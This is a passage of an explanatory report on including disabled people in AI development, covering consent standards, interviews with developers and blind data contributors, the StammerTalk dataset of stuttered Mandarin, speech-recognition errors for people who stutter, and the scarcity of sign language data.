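- **Consent and alternatives.** Organisations must not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and an alternative that is equally available, timely, affordable and convenient. A blind student could refuse exam software that monitors eye movements and have a human invigilator instead, without penalty.
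- **Control over data.** Disabled people who agreed to the use of their data can withdraw at any time without negative consequences. If an organisation collected data without consent, it must involve disabled people in deciding how to use it.
- **Stopping.** An organisation must stop using a system that no longer meets the criteria for accessibility or equity until it has fixed the problem.

The standard also requires anonymisation that makes re-identification impossible. For a person who moves in a rare way, that could rule out storing the footage that would train a car to predict their movements.

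Consent and alternatives work best where an organisation deals with a known person, as in an exam or a job application. A pedestrian cannot refuse to meet a driverless car or ask for one with a human driver. The standard's clause on threats of serious or irreversible harm suits her better. It bars organisations from using a lack of "quantifiable certainty" as a reason to postpone effective prevention. That would favour making cars slow down near anyone whose movements they cannot predict, without first collecting thousands of examples. The standard leaves organisations to agree a numerical limit on acceptable risk with national disability organisations and accessibility experts.

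## What AI developers and blind data contributors each want from inclusion

Interviews with AI developers and disabled people suggest that the two groups would bring different worries to any negotiation over acceptable risk. Developers who want to include disabled people describe a shortage of data, participants, time and money. Blind people who have supplied data ask who will use it and for what. Views differ within each group, and some people belong to both.

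### Developers who want inclusion but struggle to arrange it

Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 people who work on generative AI at a large technology company, where the researchers also worked. They chose the participants from 81 volunteers to cover a range of jobs, including data scientist, product manager, safety analyst and user-experience researcher. Seven participants said they were disabled, sixteen said they were not, and two preferred not to say.

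All 25 thought it important to include disabled people, but their jobs shaped what they meant by it. Data scientists and machine-learning specialists mostly talked about access to data from or about disabled people, while user-experience researchers talked about inviting disabled people to try products. One research engineer took a broader view and thought that the people a system represents "ought to have a say in shaping that".

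The data scientists rarely had the data they wanted. One found that some of the speech recordings they were analysing were unintelligible, and a colleague said these most likely came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this or had a plan for such recordings, so the data scientist left them out. This closely resembles the data "cleaning" that worries Treviranus. User complaints might not reveal the gap either because, as another data scientist pointed out, people who cannot converse with a voice product also cannot tell the company so.

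Recruiting people for product tests was little easier. A user-experience manager described a target of 10% disabled participants, which means that two people in a study of 20 have to represent every kind of disability. If one in ten disabled recruits were blind, about four in five such studies would include no blind people. The company's standard screening form was also too brief to find particular groups. When an image generator produced faulty pictures of people with limb differences, one team tried to gather colleagues with prosthetic limbs to advise on the problem but could not assemble a group.

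Teams also tended to overlook disability when they tested products for bias. One safety analyst said that her team's tests covered gender, race and religion but never focused on disability. Another analyst reviewed software that detects people in images. Its developers had compared its performance across skin tones, genders and ages, and they seemed confused when the analyst asked whether they had tested it on disabled people. Disability was rarely a priority, though nobody had explicitly excluded it.

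More data about disabled people would not have solved every problem these practitioners described. The research engineer found that an early model's output over-represented wheelchair users and people with cerebral palsy, which he traced to particular training data. That data included disabled people, but it led the model to represent them narrowly. He never tried to correct the problem, because changing the training data was complicated.

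### Blind people deciding whether to share their photographs

Blind people have supplied many of the photographs in accessibility datasets, although they cannot look through the pictures to check what they reveal. Kamikubo, Lee and Kacorri (2023), in *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets*, studied how 13 blind people weighed whether to share such photographs. At home, each participant wore smart glasses with a camera and taught an app to recognise six objects. Participants chose three of the objects, and the researchers supplied the other three, which were bags of snacks that looked different but felt almost the same. Participants took an average of 222 photographs each. The researchers then interviewed them, usually within a week, about releasing the photographs and labels in a public AI dataset. Participants were therefore considering real pictures of their own homes, whereas earlier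 studies had asked disabled people about hypothetical datasets.

Ten of the 13 interviewees named a benefit of sharing data before the interviewer suggested any, and six of those ten mentioned better object recognition. The interviewer then described a robot that could fetch things for anybody, and 11 said this made them more open to sharing. Some liked the idea of helping people with other disabilities, such as trouble moving around.

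Only four participants named a risk unprompted. Three of them worried about what other people might do with the data, such as aiming advertisements at blind people. The interviewer then raised two risks. Somebody might recognise a contributor from published details such as age and a guide dog, or might build software to detect that a blind person had taken a photograph. Ten participants had little or no concern about the first risk, and 11 were not greatly worried by the second. A 71-year-old man said he could live with strangers knowing that somebody his age had photographed a bag of crisps. Others sounded more resigned than reassured, and one thought people had "either got numb or gave up".

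Their comfort depended on what the data showed and who could access it. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 1 (not comfortable at all) to 7 (very comfortable).

| What participants would share | Anyone can download it | Users need approval for a stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of objects | 4 | 7 |
| Photographs of medication | 3 | 4 |
| Photographs taken at work or school with other people present | 2 | 3 |
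| City of residence | 2 | 5 |
| Name or contact details | 1 | 1 |

Requiring approval made participants much more willing to share videos, but it had little effect on their willingness to share pictures of medication or of colleagues who had not agreed to appear. This matters for representativeness because blind people often need help identifying medication, and a recogniser cannot learn to identify it without pictures. Participants also disagreed in ways the medians do not show, as five gave higher ratings to sharing even their names or contact details with approved users.

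Nine participants wanted to limit reuse to certain fields or purposes, such as only research or only object recognition. Community licences are one way to write down such limits. One participant cautioned that a research-only rule would force developers to start collecting data again once they had a product ready to sell. Five wanted the law to punish people who misuse data. Another participant had little faith in lawmakers and expected companies to escape European data law by moving the data out of Europe.

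Participants were more comfortable with public universities and disability organisations (median 6) than with large technology companies (4) or small start-ups (3). These ratings may partly reflect who ran the study, since Kamikubo and colleagues work at a public university and some participants may have joined its earlier studies. The team notes that when researchers at a company asked disabled people similar questions, large technology companies scored about as well as universities.

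### What changed when contributors could check their pictures

Ten of the 13 came back for a second study, described in *AccessShare* (Kamikubo, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, 2024). AccessShare is a web page that lets blind people go through their photographs with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. Each picture has an automatic description of whether it seems to contain a face or a hand, and whether it is blurred or cropped. Participants tried the page, discussed it with a researcher over video, and decided what to release.

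Four participants shared all their photographs, three shared some and three refused. One of those who refused had been inclined to share until she learned that family portraits on the wall appeared in all her pictures. Another found the automatic descriptions too unreliable to base a decision on, and the software had in fact missed most of the small faces visible on a laptop screen. The third wanted information that nobody could provide about how other people would reuse the data.

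Careful participants could still overlook private content in their photographs. Two spent at least an hour going through their pictures, one of them with a sighted relative, and found nothing that worried them. Recognisable faces appeared in 87% of one person's pictures and 52% of the other's. When the researcher pointed this out, the first eventually withheld the pictures with faces, while the second still shared everything. A third participant had deliberately pointed the camera at the carpet or a wall, yet 4% of the pictures contained a letter with addresses that would have been readable in a sharper image.

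During the interviews, descriptions of possible harm had little effect on most participants. Later, when considering their own pictures, five of the ten withheld something because of privacy or missing information. Surveys that ask people in general terms whether they would share data may therefore overstate how much they would release. But the ten had also spent more time talking to researchers by then, which alone could have made them more cautious.

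A sixth participant withheld photographs because they weren't good enough. Most of the ten were reluctant to share blurred or badly framed pictures, and one minded this more than sharing a picture of a relative. Yet blind people's everyday photographs are often blurred or badly framed, so a recogniser has to learn from such pictures. If contributors remove them, the dataset won't represent blind people's photography, even though blind people contributed to it.

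Developers could easily prevent this by explaining why the bad pictures are useful. Privacy is a harder problem. In the earlier interviews, one participant thought of taking all future photographs in front of a white wall. That would keep letters and relatives out of the pictures, but it would also remove the clutter that an app has to handle in a real home.

### What people tell AI assistants

The blind participants knew they were contributing to a study, but millions of people give companies similar information just by using a chatbot. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States, five of whom were blind or had low vision, about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

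Many participants described a need without naming a condition. For example, a blind participant asks for answers without stray asterisks and mentions using a screen reader, but says nothing more personal. Six of the 12 found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, because an assistant does not judge them or cancel their taxi. Three told assistants less than they would tell someone they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that stores the conversation. Taheri and colleagues conclude that the two groups had much the same standards for disclosure but had different recipients in mind.

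In a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 60% of respondents said they would rather have AI than a person read them a sensitive document, provided the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If a technology company received the images, only 17% of disabled respondents would still prefer AI.

Many assistants now carry facts from one conversation into later ones. Seven participants welcomed this because it saved them from repeatedly explaining their disability. But assistants also brought up these facts where they weren't relevant. One man with muscular dystrophy had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for him in the morning. Now, whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. People also don't always choose what an assistant remembers. Taheri and colleagues cite an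 analysis of 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked.

An assistant's memory of one user is different from a training dataset, but a company may be able to reuse the conversations that the memory came from. Five participants found reuse more acceptable if nobody could link the data to them and it served a shared purpose. One of them, who is blind and works in assistive technology, hoped that conversations with disabled people would challenge the stereotypes in training data. This participant was also among the most cautious, and explained that having a sighted spouse and a paid visual interpreting service made it possible to be cautious. A blind person without such help may give an assistant far more information without being any happier about what the company does with it.

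### What inclusion is for

Comparing these groups requires some care because all the studies are small, the participants volunteered, and the researchers asked them different questions. Moharana and colleagues asked practitioners about their projects, but not about the terms on which disabled people should give data, so the practitioners' near-silence on those terms does not prove indifference. The groups also overlap, since seven of the practitioners were disabled and the blind contributors included an application developer and an IT architect.

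Contributors and practitioners both wanted technology that works for disabled people, and both liked the idea of helping everyone else too. This wider benefit gave contributors a reason to be generous, and practitioners also used it to get funding. One research manager won over executives by presenting accessibility projects as innovations that many other people would also use, much as dropped kerbs for wheelchair users help people with pushchairs. This argument works less well for needs that few people share, such as the need for a car to predict how someone propelling a wheelchair backwards will move.

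Developers and blind contributors differed more over personal details. Developers need these to test an app for bias, but several contributors could not see how race or gender was relevant to recognising a bag of crisps. One called questions about nationality and ethnicity invasive, because discrimination is still common. Another did not object to fairness testing in principle but gave it a neutral rating, because the photographs were meant to help with object recognition.

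This reluctance may be one reason so few accessibility datasets report race or ethnicity. It also complicates Swenor's case for better disability data, since the people best placed to supply the data may doubt that anyone needs it. Developers could make the questions optional and explain how they will use the answers, though people who still decline may differ from those who answer.

### What counts as a risk

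The practitioners mostly worried about products that would fail or insult disabled people. Sometimes a rule meant to make AI safer created the problem. One team was developing software that answers blind people's questions about pictures, and a filter blocked any picture classified as inappropriate, such as pornography. A safety analyst objected that sighted users could see the same pictures, and thought the company should override its own policy. A reviewer who considers only the content would see the filter as reducing risk, but for blind users it means that someone else is again deciding what they may know about.

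Contributors thought more about where their data might go and who else appeared in it. Several wanted to protect relatives and colleagues who had never agreed to take part. Some also feared wasting the researchers' time with poor photographs, a risk that privacy rules do not address.

Those rules can work against the people they protect. One user-experience researcher at the technology company wanted to study how well its internal IT support served users of assistive devices. Approval took so long that the team moved on to other priorities, and the study never took place. Colleagues also hesitated to recruit disabled people for fear of overburdening a small population. The concern is reasonable, because the same few people can end up answering every request. But one blind contributor asked what the point of joining a study would be if the researchers couldn't learn from the data. People like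 him might well prefer to be asked and decide for themselves.

### When consent ends

Researchers often ask for consent once, before they collect anything. The AccessShare study shows that this works poorly for people who don't yet know what their pictures will contain. Its researchers emailed all 13 participants after the interviews to ask whether they could release the photographs, and only two replied. Eight others answered in conversation during the second study, and the three who skipped that study never answered.

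Of the people who did not reply to the researchers at first, three later refused to have their photographs published and five were willing to share at least some. Treating silence as either agreement or refusal would therefore have gone against some participants' wishes. One of the two people who replied by email later withheld the photographs with faces, having not known before that they could share only part of their data.

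Participants disagreed about the best way to ask. Four preferred a single question at the end of the study, two preferred a phone call, and one wanted a written agreement stating the purpose and privacy protections. A developer who offers only one of these will probably lose some willing contributors.

Some contributors wanted a say in what happened to their data long after they had shared it. In the interviews, one participant thought that any third party receiving the data should also need the contributor's consent. Another wanted to see what people eventually did with the photographs, partly out of curiosity about how the technology might improve people's lives. One of the chatbot users suggested that companies keep personal information for no more than a year.

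Developers would find these wishes hard to meet. Copies of a public dataset can remain after it is withdrawn, and removing one person's influence from a trained model is technically difficult. The obstacle with the unintelligible speech recordings was more basic, because the data scientist did not know whose voices they were and so nobody could go back and ask those people whether they wanted to be included.

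The most practical time to settle consent is before release, when the contributor knows what the pictures show and can still remove some of them. One suggestion from the AccessShare sessions was to let people delete a photograph from the public collection but leave it in the one that only the research team can use. Requiring approval to access the data would extend the contributor's influence further, but someone would have to be paid to run the approval process for as long as the dataset exists.

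### Who decides

At the technology company, it was often unclear who was responsible for including disabled people. A manager on a software team described passing an accessibility fault back and forth with the hardware team "like a hot potato". Generative AI adds another party, because one team may train a model that another uses to build a product for outside customers. The research manager said that every project on AI and accessibility came back to who would pay.

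Disabled employees filled some of the gap as volunteers. They had formed a group that collected feedback on products, met senior managers and pressed for accessibility to become a company-wide goal. This gave disabled people real influence, but it relied on work outside their official jobs, which Tang and colleagues would count as crip labour.

The blind contributors could decide which of their photographs to release, but the researchers had already chosen the smart glasses, the task and the plan for a public dataset. *Including Disability in Datasets and AI Development* (Kamikubo, 2024), the doctoral dissertation that grew out of this work, criticises some disability-first datasets, which are meant to serve a disability community before any wider use, for giving blind people an even smaller role. In those projects, staff check the photographs for private details and decide which ones are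 safe. Blind people learn of the result when they are asked to retake a picture.

Contributors differed over how much help they wanted with such decisions. One reviewed the pictures with a relative, whose privacy was also at stake, and was glad of the company. Another thought a system that required sighted help defeated its own purpose, and that relying on such help had set blind people back.

Whether a contributor's conditions are met also depends on the organisation that holds the data. If somebody releases photographs only for research on object recognition, that limit has to be respected by the people who collected the data, the model team, the product team and perhaps a customer. If these teams cannot agree on who should fix a missing caption, they may also lose track of conditions a contributor set several years earlier. Contributors who want lasting control therefore need a named person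 or body with the power to refuse a use, as well as a better consent form.

### Asking both sides overlapping questions

In *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues (2025) surveyed 35 machine-learning practitioners and 10 deaf users of American Sign Language. The two groups answered overlapping questions, so their responses are easier to compare than those from separate interviews, though the study concerns sign language technology and not consent to share data. Both groups wanted their work to have real-world impact. Beyond that, the practitioners chose projects based on the availability of datasets and the chance to advance the technology, while the signers cared more about benefits to society and the involvement of Deaf advocates.

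The signers and practitioners preferred different projects. Nine of the ten signers gave priority to translating signing into speech in real time. The practitioners' most popular topic, chosen by 57% of them but only one signer, was getting software to understand sign language. Ten people cannot represent all signers. The two aims are also less opposed than they appear, because software would need some understanding of signing before it could translate it.

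The researchers also paired eight signers with eight machine-learning experts and had each pair write questions that a future project should answer. Both groups worried about the ethics of collecting data and who the data would represent. The signers tended to ask "Who should we recruit?", while the machine-learning experts tended to ask "What are our resources?"

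## Stuttered speech: a dataset built and governed by people who stutter

A group of Chinese-speaking people who stutter has answered both questions for itself. Its members were frustrated with speech recognisers, which developers train mostly on fluent speech. They recruited one another, worked in the evenings and at weekends, and by the end of 2023 had recorded the first dataset of stuttered Mandarin.

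About 1% of people stutter. They may repeat a sound or a word, stretch a syllable (a prolongation), insert a filler such as "um" (an interjection) or be briefly unable to get a sound out (a block). A block can be silent, and a voice assistant that treats silence as the end of a request will stop listening before the speaker has finished.

Word error rate, the usual measure of a speech recogniser's mistakes, is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which a commercial system had a word error rate of 19.8% for people who stutter and cut off 23.8% of their utterances. *Govern With, Not For* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the word error rate could reach 50% for severe stuttering, compared with about 5% for the average consumer.

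In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025), who both stutter, tested OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, Whisper, on three-second podcast clips. The large-v3 version had a word error rate of 42% on stuttered clips and 23% on fluent ones, measured against what the speakers meant to say. The previous version's rates were 49% and 23%. The short clips provide little context, which probably raises all four rates, so the gap between stuttered and fluent speech is more informative than the rates themselves. Large-v3 dates from November 2023, and newer recognisers may do better.

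Whisper also added words that nobody had said. The older version did this in 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones, and the newer version in 2.9% and 0.9%. When one speaker repeated a sound in the word "earth", the newer version transcribed this as "oink oink oink oink oink oink", which is demeaning as well as wrong.

*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter, and about 42% said they did not use voice-based AI at all. When people who stutter don't use these tools, companies also have fewer recordings of stuttering to learn from.

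### How StammerTalk made its dataset

StammerTalk began in 2020 as a podcast and grew into an online community with hundreds of members but no budget, paid staff or legal status. In *I Want to Publicize My Stutter*, Li and Wu (2024) follow StammerTalk's data project from the beginning. One of them took part in the online conversation that produced the idea.

Two volunteers who stutter, Rong and Lezhi, did all the recording. Rong works for a speech technology company in Austria, and Lezhi is a data scientist in the United States. They met each contributor by video call for about an hour, half of it conversation and half reading voice commands aloud. Anybody who identified as a person who stutters could take part, without a test or diagnosis. The first announcement drew more than 40 people within days, and a second brought the total to 70. Including the two interviewers, the dataset has 72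 speakers and about 50 hours of usable speech.

Contributors received 100 yuan (about $14), some of it from Rong's own pocket. Of the 55 who answered a survey, 49 listed the project's meaningfulness among their most important reasons for taking part, and 19 listed payment. All but three were satisfied with the session, and many valued talking to someone else who stuttered. Rong had personally invited them to take the survey, so some may have been reluctant to complain.

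The friendly atmosphere unexpectedly led many contributors to relax and stutter less than usual. Toyin and colleagues found that most people with a stutter stutter much more under pressure, for instance in interviews or with a supervisor. A dataset can therefore include people who stutter but miss the situations in which a speech recogniser is most likely to fail them. Lezhi sometimes asked harder questions to make a conversation feel like a job interview. The interviewers also encouraged contributors to stutter on purpose, which about a third found difficult. Some of the stuttering in the recordings is therefore imitated, though by people who stutter.

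Of the 55 contributors who answered the survey, 48 were under 35, and nearly two-thirds were men. Most had been to therapy, a self-help group or some other activity for people who stutter, so the data probably includes few people who hide their stutter and avoid such groups.

A data company in China transcribed the recordings for free. Its annotators did not stutter, and Rong trained them over three rounds of corrections. He asked for verbatim transcripts, including every repetition, to keep the stutters in the record. This made the work slower and harder.

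Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, call the project an excellent example of participation but point to a limit. The people who supplied their voices had far more in common with the core team than with a technology company, but the team had designed the project without them.

### What the recordings did for accuracy

Fine-tuning on the dataset has improved how well existing speech models, including Whisper, recognise stuttered Mandarin. *Our Collective Voices* (2025) presents such fine-tuning as a way to reduce the bias towards fluent speech.

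*Leveraging LLM for Stuttering Speech* (2025) reports results by stuttering severity for a system developed with the recordings. The system passes an encoding of the speech to a language model. The researchers compared a version that used only this encoding with one that also used an encoding of the stuttering. They counted errors by character rather than by word, as is usual for Mandarin.

| Speech | Character error rate, speech encoding only | With stuttering encoding added |
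|---|---|---|
| Mild stuttering | 7.97% | 4.96% |
| Moderate stuttering | 12.24% | 6.64% |
| Severe stuttering | 15.87% | 5.46% |
| Conversation | 10.03% | 7.06% |
| Voice commands | 9.69% | 1.32% |

The extra information helped people with severe stutters most. The gap in error rates between severe and mild stuttering fell from almost eight percentage points to half a point. But the improvement was much greater for commands than for conversation. Contributors read the commands from a prepared list, so the system may partly have learned which commands to expect. The error rate for conversation fell by less than a third, and that figure is a better guide to how the system would handle a phone call.

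### Transcribing a stutter, detecting it or removing it

The system transcribed stuttered speech better when it had information about the stuttering itself. Other developers can use the same information for purposes that some people who stutter would reject.

Stuttered speech can be transcribed verbatim or as the speaker intended it. If a man says "call call call Mum" to his phone, the verbatim transcript has all four words and the intended transcript is "call Mum". Software that writes "call Mum" has a word error rate of 0% against the intended transcript and 50% against the verbatim one, because two of the four words are missing. If it writes all four words, the rates are 100% and 0%. The phrase "words actually said" in the definition of word error rate obscures this choice. As with cost and illness in the hospital data, more recordings will only make a model better at producing the kind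 of transcript used as labels.

Making a speech recognition system better at producing clean transcripts can make it worse at recording stutters. When a speaker in Sridhar and Wu's sample repeated the first sound of "just", the older version of Whisper wrote "So, j-j-j-j-j-just" and the newer one wrote "so just". Somebody dictating a message would prefer the newer version, but a speech therapist assessing the stutter would need the older one.

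Toyin and colleagues found roughly this division in their survey, which also covered 30 speech therapists. People who stutter generally rated intended transcripts as more useful, while therapists preferred verbatim ones. Toyin and colleagues also reviewed speech recognition papers and found that about 59% aimed at intended transcripts, though they frequently had to infer the goal from the data or the scoring because the researchers hadn't stated it.

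Most researchers in the field do not work on transcription. Toyin and colleagues reviewed 228 papers on stuttered speech published between 2010 and October 2025, and found that 170 dealt with identifying stuttering, 96 of them exclusively. Fewer than 20% of the 228 reported working with therapists or people who stutter, usually to collect or label data and rarely to decide what to build.

StammerTalk announced its project as a way to improve speech AI for people who stutter, but researchers have also used the recordings to detect stuttering. *Findings of the 2024 Mandarin Stuttering Event Detection and Automatic Speech Recognition Challenge* describes a competition with one task for transcribing the speech and another for detecting the stutters. *Multilingual Stutter Event Detection for English, German, and Mandarin Speech* (2026) combines the recordings with English and German ones to train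 detectors. A detector could help a voice assistant wait through a block or save a therapist hours of counting stutters. An employer could also use one to identify applicants who stutter from recorded interviews.

Some developers go further and remove the stutter. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) describes software that transcribes stuttered speech, uses several AI agents to repair the text, and reads the result aloud in a fluent synthetic voice in real time. *STEAMROLLER* reports that people who tried it were very satisfied. The International Stuttering Association's *Declaration of the Right to Stutter*, which stuttering organisations in several countries have signed, objects to the expectation behind such tools: "It is our right to speak as we do." The declaration accepts that individuals may wish to speak differently, but objects to a world that makes room only for those who do. A tool that produces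 fluent speech on demand could strengthen the expectation of fluency even if every user chose it freely.

Both groups in the survey by Toyin and colleagues saw some value in a tool that detects whether a recording contains stuttering, but preferred one that shows when it happens. Among respondents who stutter and had a clear preference, about 65% chose the more detailed tool. One wanted an app that would show "the moments or words where I stumble the most". Of 72 papers with "detection" in the title, however, only six located stutters in time, while the others sorted short clips into categories.

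The researchers recruited respondents through therapists' professional networks and local communities. People who have never sought therapy, or who dislike it, may want such tools less.

### Donated speech and synthetic speech

In the same survey, people who stutter were very willing to donate recordings, both anonymously and under their own names. Meanwhile, researchers were working on synthetic stuttering, which first appeared in the reviewed papers in 2021 and features in 28% of those about data. People who stutter were offering more than researchers took, whereas critics of inclusion usually worry that companies will take more from a group than it wants to give.

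Answering a survey is easier than recording an hour of speech, and half of the blind contributors in the AccessShare study withheld some photographs after considering what they showed. But StammerTalk filled its sessions quickly, which suggests that the willingness is real, at least when people trust whoever is asking.

Developers can make any amount of synthetic stuttered speech without asking for consent, protecting anyone's privacy or paying annotators. They also know where each stutter is and what the fluent sentence was, so they already have both kinds of transcript. For languages with no recordings, synthetic speech may be the only quick option. Of the 228 papers, 152 covered English and 17 Mandarin, and most other languages appeared in three or fewer. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Whisper on synthetic stuttering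 reduced its errors on stuttered input without making it worse on fluent speech.

The weakness of synthetic stuttering is that the developer has to know in advance what stuttering sounds like. LibriStutter, an influential English dataset, consists of audiobook recordings by 50 fluent readers, into which its makers inserted repetitions, prolongations and interjections. They left out blocks, the silences that lead voice assistants to stop listening. The recordings also keep the breathing and tone of voice of people who are not stuttering. In one test cited by Sridhar and Wu, fine-tuning on synthetic stuttering reduced word error rate by a relative 5.7%, which would lower a rate of 20% to just under 19%.

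Synthetic speech therefore works best as a supplement to recordings. If it replaces them, developers also lose their main reason to talk to people who stutter, who might have told them about the blocks.

### Which uses contributors accept

People who stutter are more willing to donate recordings of their speech for some uses than for others. Li, Liu and colleagues interviewed eight advocates, six of whom stutter, and then surveyed 149 people who stutter, 83 in China and 66 in the United States. Respondents rated how acceptable five uses of their speech were on a scale from 1 to 5.

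| Use | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research | 4.71 | 4.36 |
| Training speech therapists | 4.59 | 4.41 |
| Improving technology | 4.52 | 4.32 |
| Raising public awareness | 4.37 | 4.42 |
| Developing commercial products | 4.31 | 3.20 |

Li and colleagues conclude that people in both countries favoured uses that benefit the stuttering community over commercial ones. The American ratings fit this conclusion well, but the Chinese ratings fit it less well because respondents in China found commercial products almost as acceptable as public awareness work. Still, people in both countries were more hesitant to give recordings to companies than to universities or stuttering charities.

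These preferences are hard to reconcile, because companies make most everyday speech recognisers. StammerTalk's contributors agreed only to non-commercial uses. That prevents companies from profiting from their voices, but it could also keep the recordings from the engineers best placed to stop phones from cutting off people who stutter. One solution would be for the community to let companies use the data for agreed purposes, such as accessibility.

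One of the advocates, who helps to run a database of disfluent speech, had refused a request to use it in an art installation. "That is not why people gave us these recordings," she said. Another advocate helps to run the Library of Disfluent Voices, whose contributors knew from the start that their recordings would go into music and appear online. Many gave their real names. Art was an acceptable use of the Library but not of the database because the contributors had agreed to different uses.

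Respondents were moderately to highly worried about misuse. On a five-point scale, the Chinese group's concern averaged 3.83 for technology that discriminates against people who stutter and 3.95 for harmful AI-generated content. The American averages were 3.44 and 3.65. Chinese respondents also reported more negative feelings about their own stuttering, which may make exposure worse for them.

### What contributors ask for after consenting, and why it is hard to deliver

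Two of the advocates had given recordings to earlier projects and never learned what came of them. The American and Chinese survey respondents wanted more than initial consent. Each group's average importance ratings for four protections fell between 3.71 and 4.36 out of 5: checks on who wants the data and why, regular updates on how it is used, a way to ask questions, and an easy way to delete their recordings. The Americans gave the lowest rating to regular updates, which mattered significantly more to the Chinese respondents. Both groups cared more about knowing who had access than about being paid.

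Some of this is achievable. The database manager who turned down the art installation also deleted a contributor's recordings when asked to several years later. But she had the support of a university's ethics procedures and an established platform. The Library of Disfluent Voices was short of time and took most of its release form from ChatGPT. The form allowed broad future uses, and the library's organiser realised only afterwards that a technology company might want the recordings for something else. A podcaster who records people who stutter found that she was personally liable for any legal claim because she could not yet afford to set up a company.

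Data law added to the burden. Two advocates who had collected Mandarin recordings needed nearly a year and a lot of legal help to work out how to share them with researchers outside China. Volunteers also removed names and other personal details from recordings by hand. They could not be sure that this protected the speakers, who may be recognisable from their voice and pattern of stuttering.

StammerTalk's two organisers disagreed about how much to release. Rong favoured publishing the recordings under a non-commercial licence. Lezhi worried about privacy and legal risk and preferred to release only analyses and trained models. The recordings are now available for research. Lezhi's plan would have kept more control over later uses, but it would have prevented outside researchers from listening to the speech, checking the labels or trying a different method.

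Community control therefore leaves the community to resolve the conflict between openness and protection, and the people who do this are often unpaid and work on it after their jobs. A company that wants recordings of stuttered speech could pay for the lawyers and the deletion service while leaving decisions about access to the community.

### What annotators who stutter notice

People who stutter also have knowledge that affects the quality of the labels. SEP-28k, the largest public English dataset of stuttering, has about 28,000 clips from podcasts. Its makers trained annotators with written definitions and examples, but the annotators were not clinicians and probably did not stutter. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.62 for word repetitions, 0.25 for blocks and 0.11 for prolongations.

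Charan Sridhar relabelled 2,621 of these clips for the Whisper test and changed the labels on more than a quarter of them, although he had mostly chosen clips on which the original annotators agreed. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) reports 939 instances in which the original annotators had marked a type of stutter that Sridhar did not hear, and 352 in which they had missed one that he did. Many of the false alarms were ordinary hesitation, such as a long "um" from somebody thinking about a question, so a model trained on the original labels would learn to find stuttering in fluent speech.

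Tang, Li and Wu then interviewed Sridhar and Rong about how they tell the difference. Sridhar listens for strain in the voice and changes in breathing and speed. Rong can hear small sounds from the teeth or vocal cords when somebody is struggling during a pause, and can often tell when a speaker has swapped a difficult word for an easier one. Sridhar compared a prolongation to slowly pushing open a heavy door and a block to repeatedly bumping into a jammed one. Under the Cripping AI framework, researchers should respect this kind of knowledge, which comes from living with a disability.

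Such knowledge could help explain why recognisers interrupt people. Developers often cut silence out of recordings before training because they assume it contains no speech. This removes silent blocks, which are part of a speaker's sentence, so the model does not learn to wait for the rest. Annotation software can also miss these blocks. A therapist in the study noticed that the automatic timestamps skipped quiet blocks and prolongations just before or after a word, so an annotator who played only the marked segments would not hear them.

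The researchers wrote new annotation guidelines with two people who stutter and work in AI and two speech therapists, one of whom also stutters. Annotators put repeated sounds in brackets and mark each type of stutter with a symbol. Deleting the brackets and their contents leaves a transcript of what the speaker intended to say, while deleting only the brackets and symbols leaves a verbatim one. The same labels can therefore serve both a person dictating a message and a therapist.

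Annotators still disagreed on some clips despite the guidelines. Sridhar heard a slight block in one recording that Wu, who also stutters, could not hear after replaying it. He found breathing a useful clue, but the therapist who stutters warned against relying on it, because people also change their breathing to avoid a stutter. The researchers replaced majority voting with a process in which one person labels a recording and others review it.

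They also showed four contributors the labels on their own speech. One of them, Tatianna, agreed that a passage sounded like repetition but knew from experience that it was a block. No one else, however well trained, could have corrected that label. She also wished she had a verbatim record of a job interview in which her stutter was mistaken for incompetence. The contributors wanted smooth transcripts for text messages and voice commands, but several valued verbatim ones for explaining stuttering to strangers. Toyin and colleagues found a preference for intended transcripts, but these responses suggest that users should be able to switch between intended and verbatim versions.

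The guidelines may not suit everyone who stutters, because so few people took part and several of them were experienced advocates or AI professionals. One of the therapists and one of the contributors now review the labels for a new English dataset, which had recordings from 51 people when the study began. Tang, Li and Wu did not train a recogniser on the new labels, so it remains to be tested whether better annotation leads to fewer interruptions.

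## Sign language AI: more signing data without Deaf leadership

A speech recogniser for people who stutter can build on huge collections of fluent speech in the same language, but developers of sign language AI have no comparable data to start from. Sign languages have their own grammars and no widely used written form, so developers must train their models on video. *ASL Citizen* (Desai, Berger and colleagues, 2023) reports that there are more than 300 sign languages and that about 70 million deaf people use one as their main language.

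Datasets for translating between written languages often contain tens or hundreds of millions of sentence pairs. The largest signing dataset has about two million sentences across 25 languages, according to *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2026). Labelling is expensive because it requires someone fluent in both languages. Signs also run together without clear boundaries and rarely match words one to one.

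### Why signers are hard to anonymise

Signers express part of the grammar with their faces. In American Sign Language (ASL), "Are Jen and Joe married?" can differ from "Jen and Joe are married" only in the raised eyebrows. Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*, tested a leading open translation model on 93 such questions. The model rated the English question as more likely than the matching statement for 9% of them, whereas guessing would have scored 50%. It favoured statements almost regardless of the video, and covering the signer's eyes and eyebrows left its score unchanged.

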